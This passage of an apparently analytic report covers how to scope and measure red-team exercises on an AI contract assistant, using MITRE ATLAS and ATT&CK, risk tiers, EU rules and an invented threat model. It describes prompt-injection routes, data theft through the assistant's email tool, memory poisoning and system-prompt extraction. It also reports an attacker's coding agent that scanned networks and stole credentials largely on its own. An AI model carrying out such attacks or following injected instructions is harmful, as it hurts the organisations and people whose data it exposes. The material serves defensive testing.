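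The cells also differ in importance. If the three untested techniques include theft of data through the email tool (AML.T0086), the company has skipped the step that causes the harm in T1. Disclosure of the system prompt also counts as one cell, although the company rated its impact 1 out of 5.

The coverage map has a single cell for indirect prompt injection, and testing any one route into the assistant would mark it as covered, even if the other routes were untested. An open log store or a missing permission check might not appear on the map at all, because an attacker can exploit either without attacking the AI.

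A better record has a row for each combination of technique and component, with the number of attempts and the result. With invented results, part of it might look like this:

| Technique | Component | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.001, Indirect | Email tool | 300, using 75 different emails | The model followed the instruction 4 times |
| AML.T0051.001, Indirect | Document index | 1 | The model ignored the instruction |
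| AML.T0051.001, Indirect | Long-term memory | 0 | Not tested |
| AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Email tool | 4 reached this step | The dummy contract left the company 3 times |
| AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt | Model | 500, by script | The model disclosed the prompt 35 times; it contained no secrets |

On a coverage map, these five rows would become three coloured cells. The map would not show that nobody had tested the memory, or that the testers had got a document out. The record keeps those details, and the company can still draw the map from it.

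Feffer's team at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has developed a similar record for detection. It divides each technique into "implementations", which are ways of carrying it out that behave differently. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows through the command line, PowerShell or a Registry edit, and an alarm for one method may miss the others. If a defender's alarms would catch two of eight known implementations, Feffer's team records 2/8 instead of colouring the technique green. It also scores how hard each warning sign is for an attacker to avoid and how well the sign separates attacks from normal activity.

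The example company could do the same for injection through the email tool, counting the message body, an attached document and an attached image as three routes. Somebody still has to list the routes, so the fraction has the same weakness as "12 of 15", at a finer scale. Feffer's list comes from ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of tests, so failing to cover an attack method that appears in neither would not lower the score.

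### What coverage figures have meant in practice

Virkud and colleagues examined the detection rules of three commercial security products as they stood in October 2022. The products had rules for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. Customers are less likely to act on rules that vendors rate as low or medium risk, and when the researchers removed those rules, coverage fell by about half, to 25% or 26%.

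Full coverage would not have been a sensible goal either. None of the products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. For many of those techniques, a rule would set off constant false alarms, or the activity happens where the product cannot detect it, such as on social media. The example company has a similar problem with ATLAS, because it cannot test the theft of the vendor's weights or the poisoning of the vendor's training data. A team under pressure to cover every technique would be tempted to add superficial tests for these.

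The Center for Threat-Informed Defense found the same problem in a case study of Volt Typhoon, where high coverage of the group's techniques hid gaps in the coverage of their implementations. All this evidence is about alarms. It probably applies to red-team exercises too, because a tester can label an attempt with a technique as easily as an engineer can label a rule, but nobody appears to have measured the problem in exercises on AI systems.

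### How well catalogues describe real attackers

Even a complete map would cover only the techniques in the catalogue. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), a study of techniques in reports on cyberattacks, notes that its ATT&CK data include only techniques that experts identified and then reported. Attackers may have used others that nobody noticed. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 36% of the techniques in ATT&CK did not appear in any of 22 major industry sources. Some of these may be rare and others just hard to detect, but the sources don't show which.

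*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from Anthropic, has the most detailed recent evidence on whether counting an attacker's techniques reveals how dangerous the attacker is. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders were using Claude to attack other computer systems, not AI systems, so the study uses ATT&CK rather than ATLAS. Its results therefore do not measure how often anyone attacks an assistant like the example company's.

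For each account, the team wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques it described and mapped them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics. The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100:

- up to 35 points for the threat, including the user's intent and technical skill
- up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, including whether the user had access to tools that automate actions
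- up to 30 for the actual or potential impact

Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score, whereas the example company multiplied likelihood by impact. They chose addition because, with multiplication, a single missing element would reduce the whole score to zero, even for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. They acknowledge that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

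The number of techniques an account used was a poor predictor of its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind an espionage campaign that compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had about as many, and several low-risk accounts had more. GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the agent chain the steps together. The agent scanned networks, found passwords and keys, and used them to move further in, often without waiting for a person, but a person directed the final removal of the data.

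The techniques an account used were more informative than the number of techniques. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). These accounts scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

Anthropic selected the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to map them, so they may not be typical even of the accounts it banned. The study counts only what people used Claude for, so an attacker who did half the work without Claude would seem to use a narrower range of techniques than they did. Anthropic also designed the risk score, and Claude graded the technical skill that forms part of it, though the ranking stayed almost unchanged when the researchers removed technical skill from the score. The GTG-1002 case is persuasive even without the score, because the attacker broke into real government systems with an ordinary-looking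 list of techniques.

All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category. Yet Guru and colleagues concluded that the most dangerous attackers were dangerous because an agent ran the whole attack and decided what to do next, and that ATT&CK had no identifier for this. A team can therefore label every step and still miss the most important feature of the attack. Anyone recording such an attack now should check whether one of the AI entries that MITRE added in version 20 fits.

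Comparing new data with the study also takes some work. About 55% of the accounts used T1562, Impair Defenses, but according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, version 19 revoked that entry and moved its contents to other entries. A map drawn from the study's original labels would now be missing one of the study's most common techniques.

### Which gaps in ATLAS have closed

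Critics of ATLAS have mostly complained about its coverage of agents and harmful content. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, raised the problem of agents in a March 2026 draft. The draft's count of techniques matches MITRE's September 2025 release, so part of the criticism was out of date when it appeared.

MITRE had added a lot about agents in the meantime. According to Akto, a security vendor, the November 2025 release made command and control a separate tactic, covering the ways an attacker sends orders to a system they have broken into. The January 2026 release, as AICSR summarises it, added the theft of credentials from agents' tools and case studies of compromised MCP servers, which connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. It also added a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API as a hidden channel for commands, according to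 Zenity, a security company that contributed to the release. Vectra AI reports that in February MITRE added entries for publishing a poisoned agent tool and for escaping from a restricted environment to its host machine.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) made a broader case. It compared ATLAS with other frameworks and marked it "No" for content safety, for multiple agents and tools, and for attacks through several media, such as images and sound. It also objected that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and does not prescribe controls. The table below shows whether these points applied to ATLAS in mid-2026.

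| Criticism | State of ATLAS | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' tools | Entries for misusing tools, stealing data through them and publishing poisoned ones | Largely |
| Agents' memory | Entries for poisoning it since September 2025 | Largely |
| Several agents working together | The additions described above mostly concern one agent and its tools | Not clearly |
| Attacks through several media | The entry for hidden prompts (AML.T0068) extends to instructions concealed in images | Partly |
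| Harmful content | A broad entry for external harms (AML.T0048), but no list of content types | No |
| Reliance on documented attacks | Includes techniques that have worked only in research, labelled "Feasible" | Partly |
| No prescribed controls | Lists mitigations, but not who in an organisation should apply them | Partly |

Cisco's "No" for tools was too harsh even in December 2025, because ATLAS already had an entry for misusing an agent's tools. Cisco sells AI security products, and it gave its own framework a "Yes" in every row of the comparison.

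The objection about harmful content is sounder, and MITRE may never answer it, since ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do. An employee can rely on a contract clause that the assistant invented without any attacker being involved. Cisco's framework includes 25 types of harmful content, among them hallucinations and unauthorised legal advice, alongside 40 attack techniques. Chang and colleagues argue that techniques and content belong in one framework because attackers often use one to produce the other, as when a jailbreak gets a model to write malware. They recommend testing whether various jailbreak methods can produce each type of harmful content.

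This is a reasonable plan for a public chatbot. But Cisco lists five kinds of jailbreak, and five times 25 makes 125 cells to fill. Most of those cells would matter little to a company whose assistant searches contracts for its own staff. That company could add one scope item for contract clauses the assistant invents, and leave out animal abuse. A more complete catalogue makes a team less likely to forget something, but the team still has to choose what to test.

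Cisco's new framework also has a labelling problem. Its report uses AITech-1.3 for prompt injection among several agents in the body, but for goal manipulation in the appendix.

### Would two people choose the same label?

Maps from two teams are comparable only if both teams would label the same attack the same way. Researchers have measured this agreement for ATT&CK, but apparently not for ATLAS. Their results vary widely, mainly because they set people different tasks.

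Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two of the three products they studied had rules for. The products agreed on only 37 of the 296 technique labels, or 12.5%. For 19 of the threats, no two products had a label in common. Some of this difference is legitimate, since two rules for the same malware may detect different behaviour. But the researchers also found two almost identical rules for detecting suspicious uses of a program that queries internet addresses. One vendor had labelled its rule as command and control and the other as exfiltration, so analysts using the two products would reach different conclusions about whether the attacker was sending orders or stealing data.

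Beginners also struggle to map attacks to ATT&CK techniques. *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?* (Savchenko, 2025) reports preliminary results from exercises in which 44 computer science students had to reconstruct attacks from the traces left behind. They recognised about 80% of the attackers' actions but misclassified about two thirds when mapping them to techniques. For a command that lists shared network drives, 61.5% chose Network Share Discovery, and the other answers included seven more techniques. Savchenko's university is now running a larger study with professionals.

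Trained people with written instructions do much better. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators who followed a guideline reached a kappa of 0.76 when deciding which techniques each sentence of a threat report described. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers reached a weighted kappa of 0.67 on whether existing ATT&CK labels were correct, which is an easier task because an answer has already been proposed.

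The example company can write down its own rules, such as when to call an injection Indirect and when Triggered. Two testers can then label each finding separately and discuss the differences. This takes little effort for a handful of findings. The company's map still won't be comparable with one from a team that used other rules, so anyone comparing two vendors should ask for the plain descriptions of the attacks.

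Despite its name, MITRE's research on "ambiguous techniques" concerns a different problem from this disagreement. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) defines an ambiguous technique as one whose visible traces are not enough to show whether the intent was malicious, even when it is clear which technique was used. Looking up a computer's network settings is an example, since administrators do it too. A follow-up from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) identifies the minimum data needed to detect such techniques and scores how much confidence they justify.

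Red-teamers know their own intent when they label a finding, but the company's security staff have to infer it from logs. When the assistant emails a contract to an outside address, the log looks much the same whether an employee or a stranger's message caused it. A technique can therefore count as "covered" because a test succeeded and raised an alarm, even if nobody could act on that alarm.

### Why use a catalogue at all

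MITRE does not recommend using coverage as a score, and its guidelines warn against treating ATT&CK as a bingo card. A MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels might even be a good thing. The researchers agree that experienced people can work with varied labels when the purpose is to explain an attack, but they object to counting the labels and calling the total a measure of security.

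A rough label is often enough to explain an attack or find similar ones. If the example company tells its vendor that an attack used AML.T0051.001, the vendor can look for similar reports from other customers, even if some of them chose a neighbouring label. Without common labels, someone would have to read every report. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams could structure and automate much of their testing with frameworks like ATT&CK, which also help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first and coordinate the response.

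Empty cells in a map are also useful, even if the company never fills them. If nobody has coloured the entry for poisoning an agent's memory, a tester may ask why and discover that the team's software starts a new conversation for every prompt.

Anthropic's study is a good argument for using catalogues. Guru and colleagues could compare 832 accounts only because ATT&CK gave them common categories, and the comparison showed which behaviours those categories missed. They reported these behaviours to MITRE and proposed new categories that would span the existing ones.

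## How should scope differ between risk tiers?

The example company gave its assistant 30 tester-days. That would be too much for a chatbot that reads out the canteen menu, and perhaps far too little for one that moves money. Organisations with many systems usually sort them into risk tiers by the harm each could do, and use the tiers to set how much testing each system gets.

Some laws and standards classify AI systems by the damage a breach would cause, and others by what people use them for, what the model can do, or how big its developer is. The same assistant can therefore be in the top tier of one scheme and outside the scope of another.

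### What laws and standards require

| Scheme | What decides the tier | Adversarial testing required | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal baselines | Impact of a breach | Penetration tests by independent testers, for high-impact systems only | How often, and on which systems or components |
| FedRAMP, for cloud services | Impact of a breach | Penetration tests at every level; red-team exercises at moderate and high | What the exercise consists of |
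| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | None by name, but the system must resist attacks | How to show that it does |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Capability | Adversarial testing, with a record of it | Which attackers and methods |
| AI developers' safety frameworks | Mostly capability | Whatever the developer has promised | Nearly everything |
| New York and Illinois laws | Size of the developer | No particular exercise; Illinois adds independent audits | What to test |

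US federal agencies rate a system as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains a baseline, or starting set of security controls, for each level. According to Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, a third-party copy of the control's entry, penetration testing (CA-8) and the requirement for independent testers are only in the high baseline. Red-team exercises have a separate entry, CA-8(2), which Open Security Architecture lists without a baseline. An agency can therefore meet even the high baseline without running a red-team exercise, although it may add controls where it sees a need.

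FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, is stricter. It requires red-team exercises for moderate- and high-impact systems and penetration tests for all three impact levels, according to Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises (M)(H)*, a vendor's copy of the requirements.

Both schemes leave blanks for the organisation to fill in. In CA-8, it specifies how often to test and which systems or components to test, and in CA-8(2) it specifies the exercise itself. FedRAMP publishes guidance on penetration tests, but an organisation still has to choose which attackers and routes to include, and it can justify that choice with a threat model.

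The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on how people use it. The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An assistant that searches contracts is probably not high-risk, but it could become so without any change to its components if the personnel department began using it to rank job applicants.

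Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It would be hard to show this resilience without attacking the system, but the article does not specify the attacker's skill or the number of attempts. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an official summary, adds only that the technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal challenges in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers the most capable models.

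No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Cooley, the start dates were delayed mainly because the technical standards were not ready, so companies had no finished benchmark to test against.

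**Capability.** The AI Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. If the example company's vendor provides a model in this class, the duty falls on the vendor. The vendor's tests would cover the model but not the company's email tool or document index, so they could not determine whether T1 works.

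AI developers also sort models by capability in their own safety frameworks. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards a system will get. The paper found that most developers have relied on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. These are fairly simple to run, but they set only a lower bound on the model's abilities. They also leave out how skilled its users are and what would happen if the safeguards failed.

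Some laws set requirements by company size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to how much testing a product needs. The example company develops no frontier models, so neither law applies to it, even if its assistant becomes dangerous.

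### The precedent in financial regulation

The most developed rules for scoping by tier come from European finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers how banks, insurers and other financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks. Its chapter *Digital operational resilience testing* sets two levels of testing. All but the smallest firms must run appropriate tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function. These can be as simple as a vulnerability scan. At least every three years, firms that regulators select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, which is a red-team exercise on live systems.

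Regulators select firms by their effect on the financial sector, their importance to financial stability, and their technology risks and maturity. The European Central Bank does this for the largest banks and reviews its list every year, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). In Austria, the first three-year window runs until January 2028, according to the *DORA* page of the country's financial regulator, the FMA.

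DORA says what a test must achieve, and a framework called TIBER-EU describes how to run one. The ECB first published TIBER-EU in 2018, and the EU based DORA's detailed rules on it. If the two conflict, DORA prevails. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) has these main steps:

1. The regulator notifies the firm, which forms a small control team. The firm's own defenders do not know about the test.
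2. The control team lists the firm's critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. As a rule of thumb, a test should cover no more than ten.
3. For each function, the team identifies the systems behind it and sets at least one "flag" per system. A flag is a goal for the testers, such as altering a record that should be safe. The firm's management approves the scope document, and the regulator validates it.
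4. An outside intelligence provider spends four to six weeks finding out who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords or vulnerable software. It then proposes a wide range of scenarios.
5. The control team's leader chooses at least three scenarios. Between them, they must threaten the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the firm's systems or data.
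6. The testers spend two or three weeks writing a plan, then attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, and record it.
7. The testers and the defenders write reports and replay the attack together. The firm then plans its repairs, and the regulator certifies that the test followed the rules. Nobody passes or fails.

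Under this method, a bank begins with a function, such as settling payments, and works down to the systems that support it, whereas the example company began with seven components and asked what could happen to each. If a bank used an AI assistant for such a function, it would have to consider the assistant along with the other systems, even though the rules were not written with prompt injection in mind.

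Two details would work well for AI exercises at any tier. The bank can revise its flags after reading the threat intelligence, so it does not fix its scope before it knows who might attack. The European Commission's *Content of the scope specification document* (2025), an annex to the detailed rules, also requires the bank to list all critical functions and give a reason for each one that the test leaves out.

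The example company had to exclude its vendor's servers, but under DORA a bank's test can include outsourced systems, with the supplier's participation. If this could harm the supplier's other customers, several financial firms can share a single test, for which the supplier hires the testers. No such arrangement exists for the example company, but customers of the same AI vendor could ask for something similar.

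Other parts of the method transfer less well. At most one of the three scenarios may rest on something other than intelligence about real attackers. The ECB calls this "scenario-X" and suggests using it for methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet. The record of real attacks on AI systems is much thinner. ATLAS lists only demonstrations for planted documents and false memories (T2 and T3), so a company that followed the limit strictly could have little room to test either.

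The process is also slow. Preparation can take six months and the closing stages 18 weeks or more. A bank that used all this time would take over a year to get from notification to certificate. By then, an AI vendor might have replaced its model several times.

### What can change with the tier

A higher tier should change more than the number of tester-days. If the company tripled the days for a payment assistant but testers still imitated a bored employee, it would learn little about other kinds of attackers.

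The threat model should list every component at every tier, because a team cannot know that a component is harmless until it has examined it. The tier affects which components testers attack and which attackers they imitate. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon et al., 2024) recommends using threat models to set red-teaming priorities. For catastrophic misuse, it recommends that testers simulate persistent, well-funded and strongly motivated attackers. Such attackers can spend months studying their target, so testers with only a few weeks need to be given some of that knowledge. The ECB reports that firms learn more from tests when they give testers more relevant information.

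**Attempts.** The number of failed attempts that closes an item can depend on how many tries an attacker would get before someone noticed, and what chance of a success the company would tolerate. Suppose an attacker gets k independent tries, each with a probability p of working, and the company will accept a chance q that at least one does. The highest acceptable p then satisfies (1 − p)^k = 1 − q. The company's closing rule requires n failures such that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Combining the two gives

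n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

With 20 tries and a tolerated 18% chance of a success, n is about 300, the number the company chose for T1. If the company would tolerate only a 2% chance, it needs almost 3,000. If it could tolerate a 63% chance because a success would do little harm, 60 would be enough.

**Testers.** Staff who test their own work may miss weaknesses because of the same blind spots that caused them, and they may not want to find any. DORA requires independent testers even for the yearly tests, although they can be employees. For threat-led tests, a firm that uses its own testers must hire outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders for these tests, and every firm must use an external intelligence provider.

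Ee and colleagues also ask that independent testers have the access, expertise and resources they need to do the work, and warn that a commercial API may not reveal enough for an accurate assessment. They want outsiders to have a say in the methods and scope too. Otherwise, a company could steer even an excellent team away from the weakest component.

DORA requires threat-led tests to use live systems, but its detailed rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025), warn that such tests can crash systems or destroy data. An accident does more harm at a higher tier, so the company might keep dangerous attacks on the test copy and use the live system only to confirm that its controls match the copy's.

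Kressel and colleagues define residual risk as the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. The organisation can accept it, transfer it (for example, through insurance), ignore it, or manage it in some other way. The person who accepts it should have the authority to pay for a repair or switch the system off. A developer facing a launch deadline should not be able to accept the risk of a large fraud on behalf of the whole company.

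### Three versions of the example assistant

Suppose the company runs three versions of its assistant. The simplest has no email tool and no long-term memory, and its document index contains only documents that the company has already published. The second is the assistant as described so far. The third can also approve payments to suppliers, which adds an eighth component, the payment tool, and two threats:

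- **T9:** A false invoice makes the assistant approve a payment to a criminal.
- **T10:** An employee gets the assistant to approve the employee's own claim, avoiding the rule that a second person must sign.

The choices and numbers below are illustrative. They do not come from a standard.

| | Public documents only | As described | Can also approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that testers attack | T2, T6 | T1, T2, T3, T4, T6 | T1, T2, T3, T4, T6, T7, T9, T10 |
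| Threats that only a script checks | T5, T7 | T5, T7 | T5 |
| Attacker assumed | An employee with attack prompts from the internet and a free afternoon | A stranger who can send email, or an employee with an ordinary account | A fraud gang with several weeks and knowledge of the system prompt and tools, or a dishonest employee |
| Failed attempts that close an item | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 95% upper bound on the success rate | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
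| Separate campaigns by testers who adapt | None | Two | Five |
| Tester-days | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Testers | Staff who did not build the assistant | A separate internal team or a contractor | Outside testers, with intelligence from another firm |
| Environment | Test copy | Test copy, then a few harmless tests on the live system | Test copy, then live payments of a penny between the company's own accounts |
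| Full exercise | At launch, then every two years | Every year | Twice a year |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The assistant's product manager | The director whose staff use it | The board |

Theft of the vendor's weights (T8) is outside the scope of all three versions. For the payment assistant, the company could ask for evidence of the vendor's own security tests.

The simplest version of the assistant removes three threats. It has no email tool, so it cannot send out documents (T1). It has no memory to corrupt (T3), and everyone is allowed to read everything in its index (T4). The false-document threat (T2) remains, but the attacker has to get the document onto the company's website. An altered software package (T6) could still give an intruder a foothold in the company's network, so simplifying the assistant does little to reduce this threat. The attempt counts apply only to items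 that depend on the model's behaviour, so they do not apply to T6.

Letting the assistant approve payments changes some of the old threats as well as adding new ones. In T2, an employee who received the false account number might notice that it had changed and call the supplier, but nobody would have that chance if the assistant approved the payment itself. The log store would also hold payment details and approval limits, which would be useful to a fraudster. The company raises the impact of T7 from 4 to 5, so its score reaches 10 and testers start to attack it.

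The 3,000 attempts are less reassuring than they look, since variations on a few ideas count as far fewer independent attempts. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who could send 1,000 messages undetected would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one payment.

The company would do better to make the payment assistant easier to test. For example, ordinary code in the payment tool could require a person to confirm every payment to a new account, whatever the model requests. Testers could examine this rule in a few days by trying each way around it, without knowing how often a false invoice leads the model to request a payment. They would still have to check what the person sees, because an employee who confirms 200 requests a day may stop reading them.

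The company's tiers need not match the legal ones. Paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses that Cooley lists, so the payment assistant may be outside the AI Act's high-risk class even though it could cost the company the most. If the simplest version were used to screen job applicants, it would be closer to that class than the payment assistant is. The company must meet any legal duties that apply and can then add tests where its own potential losses justify them.

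### When a system needs a new scope

A yearly exercise tests the assistant only as it is that week. Financial rules already require tests after some changes. Under DORA, central securities depositories, which keep records of who owns shares and bonds, must look for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any application that supports a critical function. The FMA expects financial firms to test after larger changes, upgrades and incidents. Similarly, according to Cooley, high-risk systems already on the market can avoid the AI Act's new duties until someone significantly changes their design.

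For the example assistant, the team could use these triggers:

| Change | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Repeats every item that depends on the model's behaviour | T1, T2 and T3, but not T4 or T6 |
| New tool or permission | Redraws the data flows, looks for new threats and checks the tier | The assistant gains access to employees' calendars |
| New data source | Asks who can write to the source and who may read it | Suppliers can upload files that the index includes, which affects T2 and T4 |
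| Newly catalogued technique | Checks whether a component is exposed and adds the method to an existing item | The ATLAS entry on stolen browser cookies suggests another way to attempt T7 |
| Incident or near miss | Revises the likelihood and repeats the relevant items | A competitor's assistant leaks files through email |

A new model can also be vulnerable to attacks that the team had ruled out, such as instructions hidden in an encoding that the old model could not read. The team should keep a list of the attacks it rules out and why, and check it when the vendor announces a new version. Some vendors change a model without changing its name, so the company should ask for notice of updates and still run its scripted tests every week.

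Permissions deserve the most attention because a small change to them can greatly increase the risk. If the payment tool only drafts payments for an employee to approve, an engineer could change one setting and let the assistant approve them instead. The drawing would have the same boxes and almost the same arrows, but the assistant would belong in the top tier. The company should require someone to recheck the tier before such a setting is changed.

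Most new catalogue entries need much less work. Writing a new scope for every monthly ATLAS release would leave the team little time for testing. Someone can read the new entries, drop those about components the assistant lacks, and pass the rest to the testers. An entry needs a new scope item only if it reveals a harm or attacker missing from the list.

A workable rule is to write a new scope when a change adds a data flow, alters who can reach a component, or increases what the assistant can do. For other changes, such as a friendlier tone in the system prompt, the team can repeat its existing tests. Small changes may add up without meeting any of these conditions, so the yearly exercise should still begin with a new diagram.

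### When the tier is wrong

A system's tier determines how much testing it gets, but the company assigns the tier before the testing that could show how dangerous the system is. If the company wrongly puts an assistant in the lowest tier, the assistant gets the tests least likely to expose the mistake. For example, the lowest tier's 60 attempts would more likely than not miss an attack that works once in 100 attempts, while the middle tier's 300 would almost certainly reveal it.

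People also have reasons to choose a low tier. A team that wants to launch soon would rather have three days of testing than 90. The same problem arises under the AI Act, because a provider can decide for itself that a system falls under an exception to the high-risk class. The Commission proposed to stop requiring such providers to register their systems in an EU database. Legislators kept the requirement but simplified the procedure. Registration lets others see the provider's claim, though it does not prove the claim is right. DORA goes further by having regulators choose which firms need the advanced tests and validate the scope.

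One reply to the objection is that a tier can be provisional. Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying a system repeatedly, from before its training until after its release, so a finding can move the system to a higher tier. Suppose testers working on the simplest assistant find an unpublished price list in its index. They should stop treating the assistant as a system that holds only public documents, even if nobody has yet managed to misuse the list. The company would move it to the middle tier and write a new scope before the exercise continued.

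This works only if the light testing finds something. The company can improve its chances by checking the assumptions behind the tier, which takes hours instead of weeks. For the lowest tier, it can compare the index with the list of published documents, list every tool the assistant can call, and confirm that nothing from one conversation carries over to the next. None of these checks depends on the model's randomness or on a tester's skill at writing prompts. The company could also give one randomly chosen low-tier system a middle-tier exercise each year. If that exercise found serious problems, the company would have reason to doubt its other low-tier classifications.

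A finding can more easily show that a tier is wrong if the tier is defined with numbers rather than a label such as "moderate". Caputo and colleagues prefer to define tiers by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, where these can be estimated. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable while a 5% chance is not. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to people's rights, they suggest defining the tiers with scenarios instead.

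A system can also move down a tier if the company removes some of the danger. Taking away the payment tool would return the third assistant to the middle tier, because an attacker could no longer use the assistant to approve anything. Instructing the model in the system prompt to beware of false invoices should not change the tier, because the testers don't yet know whether the model will obey.

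## Does scoping by component find more of what matters than open-ended probing?

Researchers have counted what red teams do far more often than they have compared what different kinds of red team find, so the evidence on this question is mostly indirect. Some of it favours open-ended probing.

### What the published papers cover

Sinha and colleagues take their counts of 99 AI papers and 69 cyber papers from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), a systematic review by an overlapping group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The reviewers compared which stages of an exercise the papers in each field mentioned. Besides leaving out pre-engagement, none of the AI papers reported scanning a system to see what it contains, analysing its vulnerabilities, or exploiting its ordinary software. A team that skips those stages will struggle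 to draw up a component-level threat model, because it never finds out what the components are.

Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a security vendor's summary of the review, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks. About 5% examined the databases that models retrieve text from, 1% examined training data, and none examined the infrastructure that hosts a model. The summary also gives the share of jailbreaking attacks as 85%, while 93 of 99 is 94%, so its figures warrant some caution. On either figure, a company that copied the typical paper would test its assistant's chat window but not its email tool, memory or log store.

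In a second review, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) cover automated red-teaming. They selected studies using the PRISMA guidelines, a standard procedure for finding and screening papers and reporting how many were dropped at each step. They describe the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a forbidden response, as the field's standard measure, but criticize it because it may change from one session to the next and depends on whether the prompts suit the application. For example, a banking chatbot's success or failure on prompts unrelated to banking would be a poor measure of the bank's risk. They propose reporting separate rates for relevant and irrelevant prompts.

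This modestly supports scoping, since somebody has to decide what is relevant before the rate means anything. But Srivastava and colleagues also describe evidence against relying on a fixed list. JailBench, a set of Chinese-language test prompts, exposed serious weaknesses that English-centred sets had missed. A threat model written by people who think only in English could have the same gap.

Neither review can show which kind of exercise finds more. Many AI papers present a new attack and test it on a model, with no host organisation to agree a scope with, so their lack of a pre-engagement stage is unsurprising. Even if every AI team had begun with a threat model, a count of papers would show only that practice had changed. Someone would have to compare the teams' results to find out whether they had discovered more serious weaknesses.

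### The case for starting from threats

Sinha and colleagues argue that a system has far more possible weaknesses than a team has time to test, and that real attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it involves AI. They conclude that testers who imitate a particular attacker's goals, resources and methods will spend their time on the weaknesses that such an attacker is most likely to use.

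Sinha and colleagues criticise much research on jailbreaks for ignoring this. A researcher may work hard to raise a jailbreak's success rate by a few percentage points without asking whether an attacker could get the same information from a web search. They accept speculative threat models, which can help researchers discover new kinds of attack, as long as the speculation has some grounding in reality.

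The argument depends on the team guessing its attackers correctly. If the example company worries only about competitors, it may never test what a bored employee could do. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* warns that testing methods that don't match an organisation's priorities can create a false sense of security. Open-ended probing is less prone to this mistake because the testers don't start with a theory of who will attack, though they still tend to try attacks they already know.

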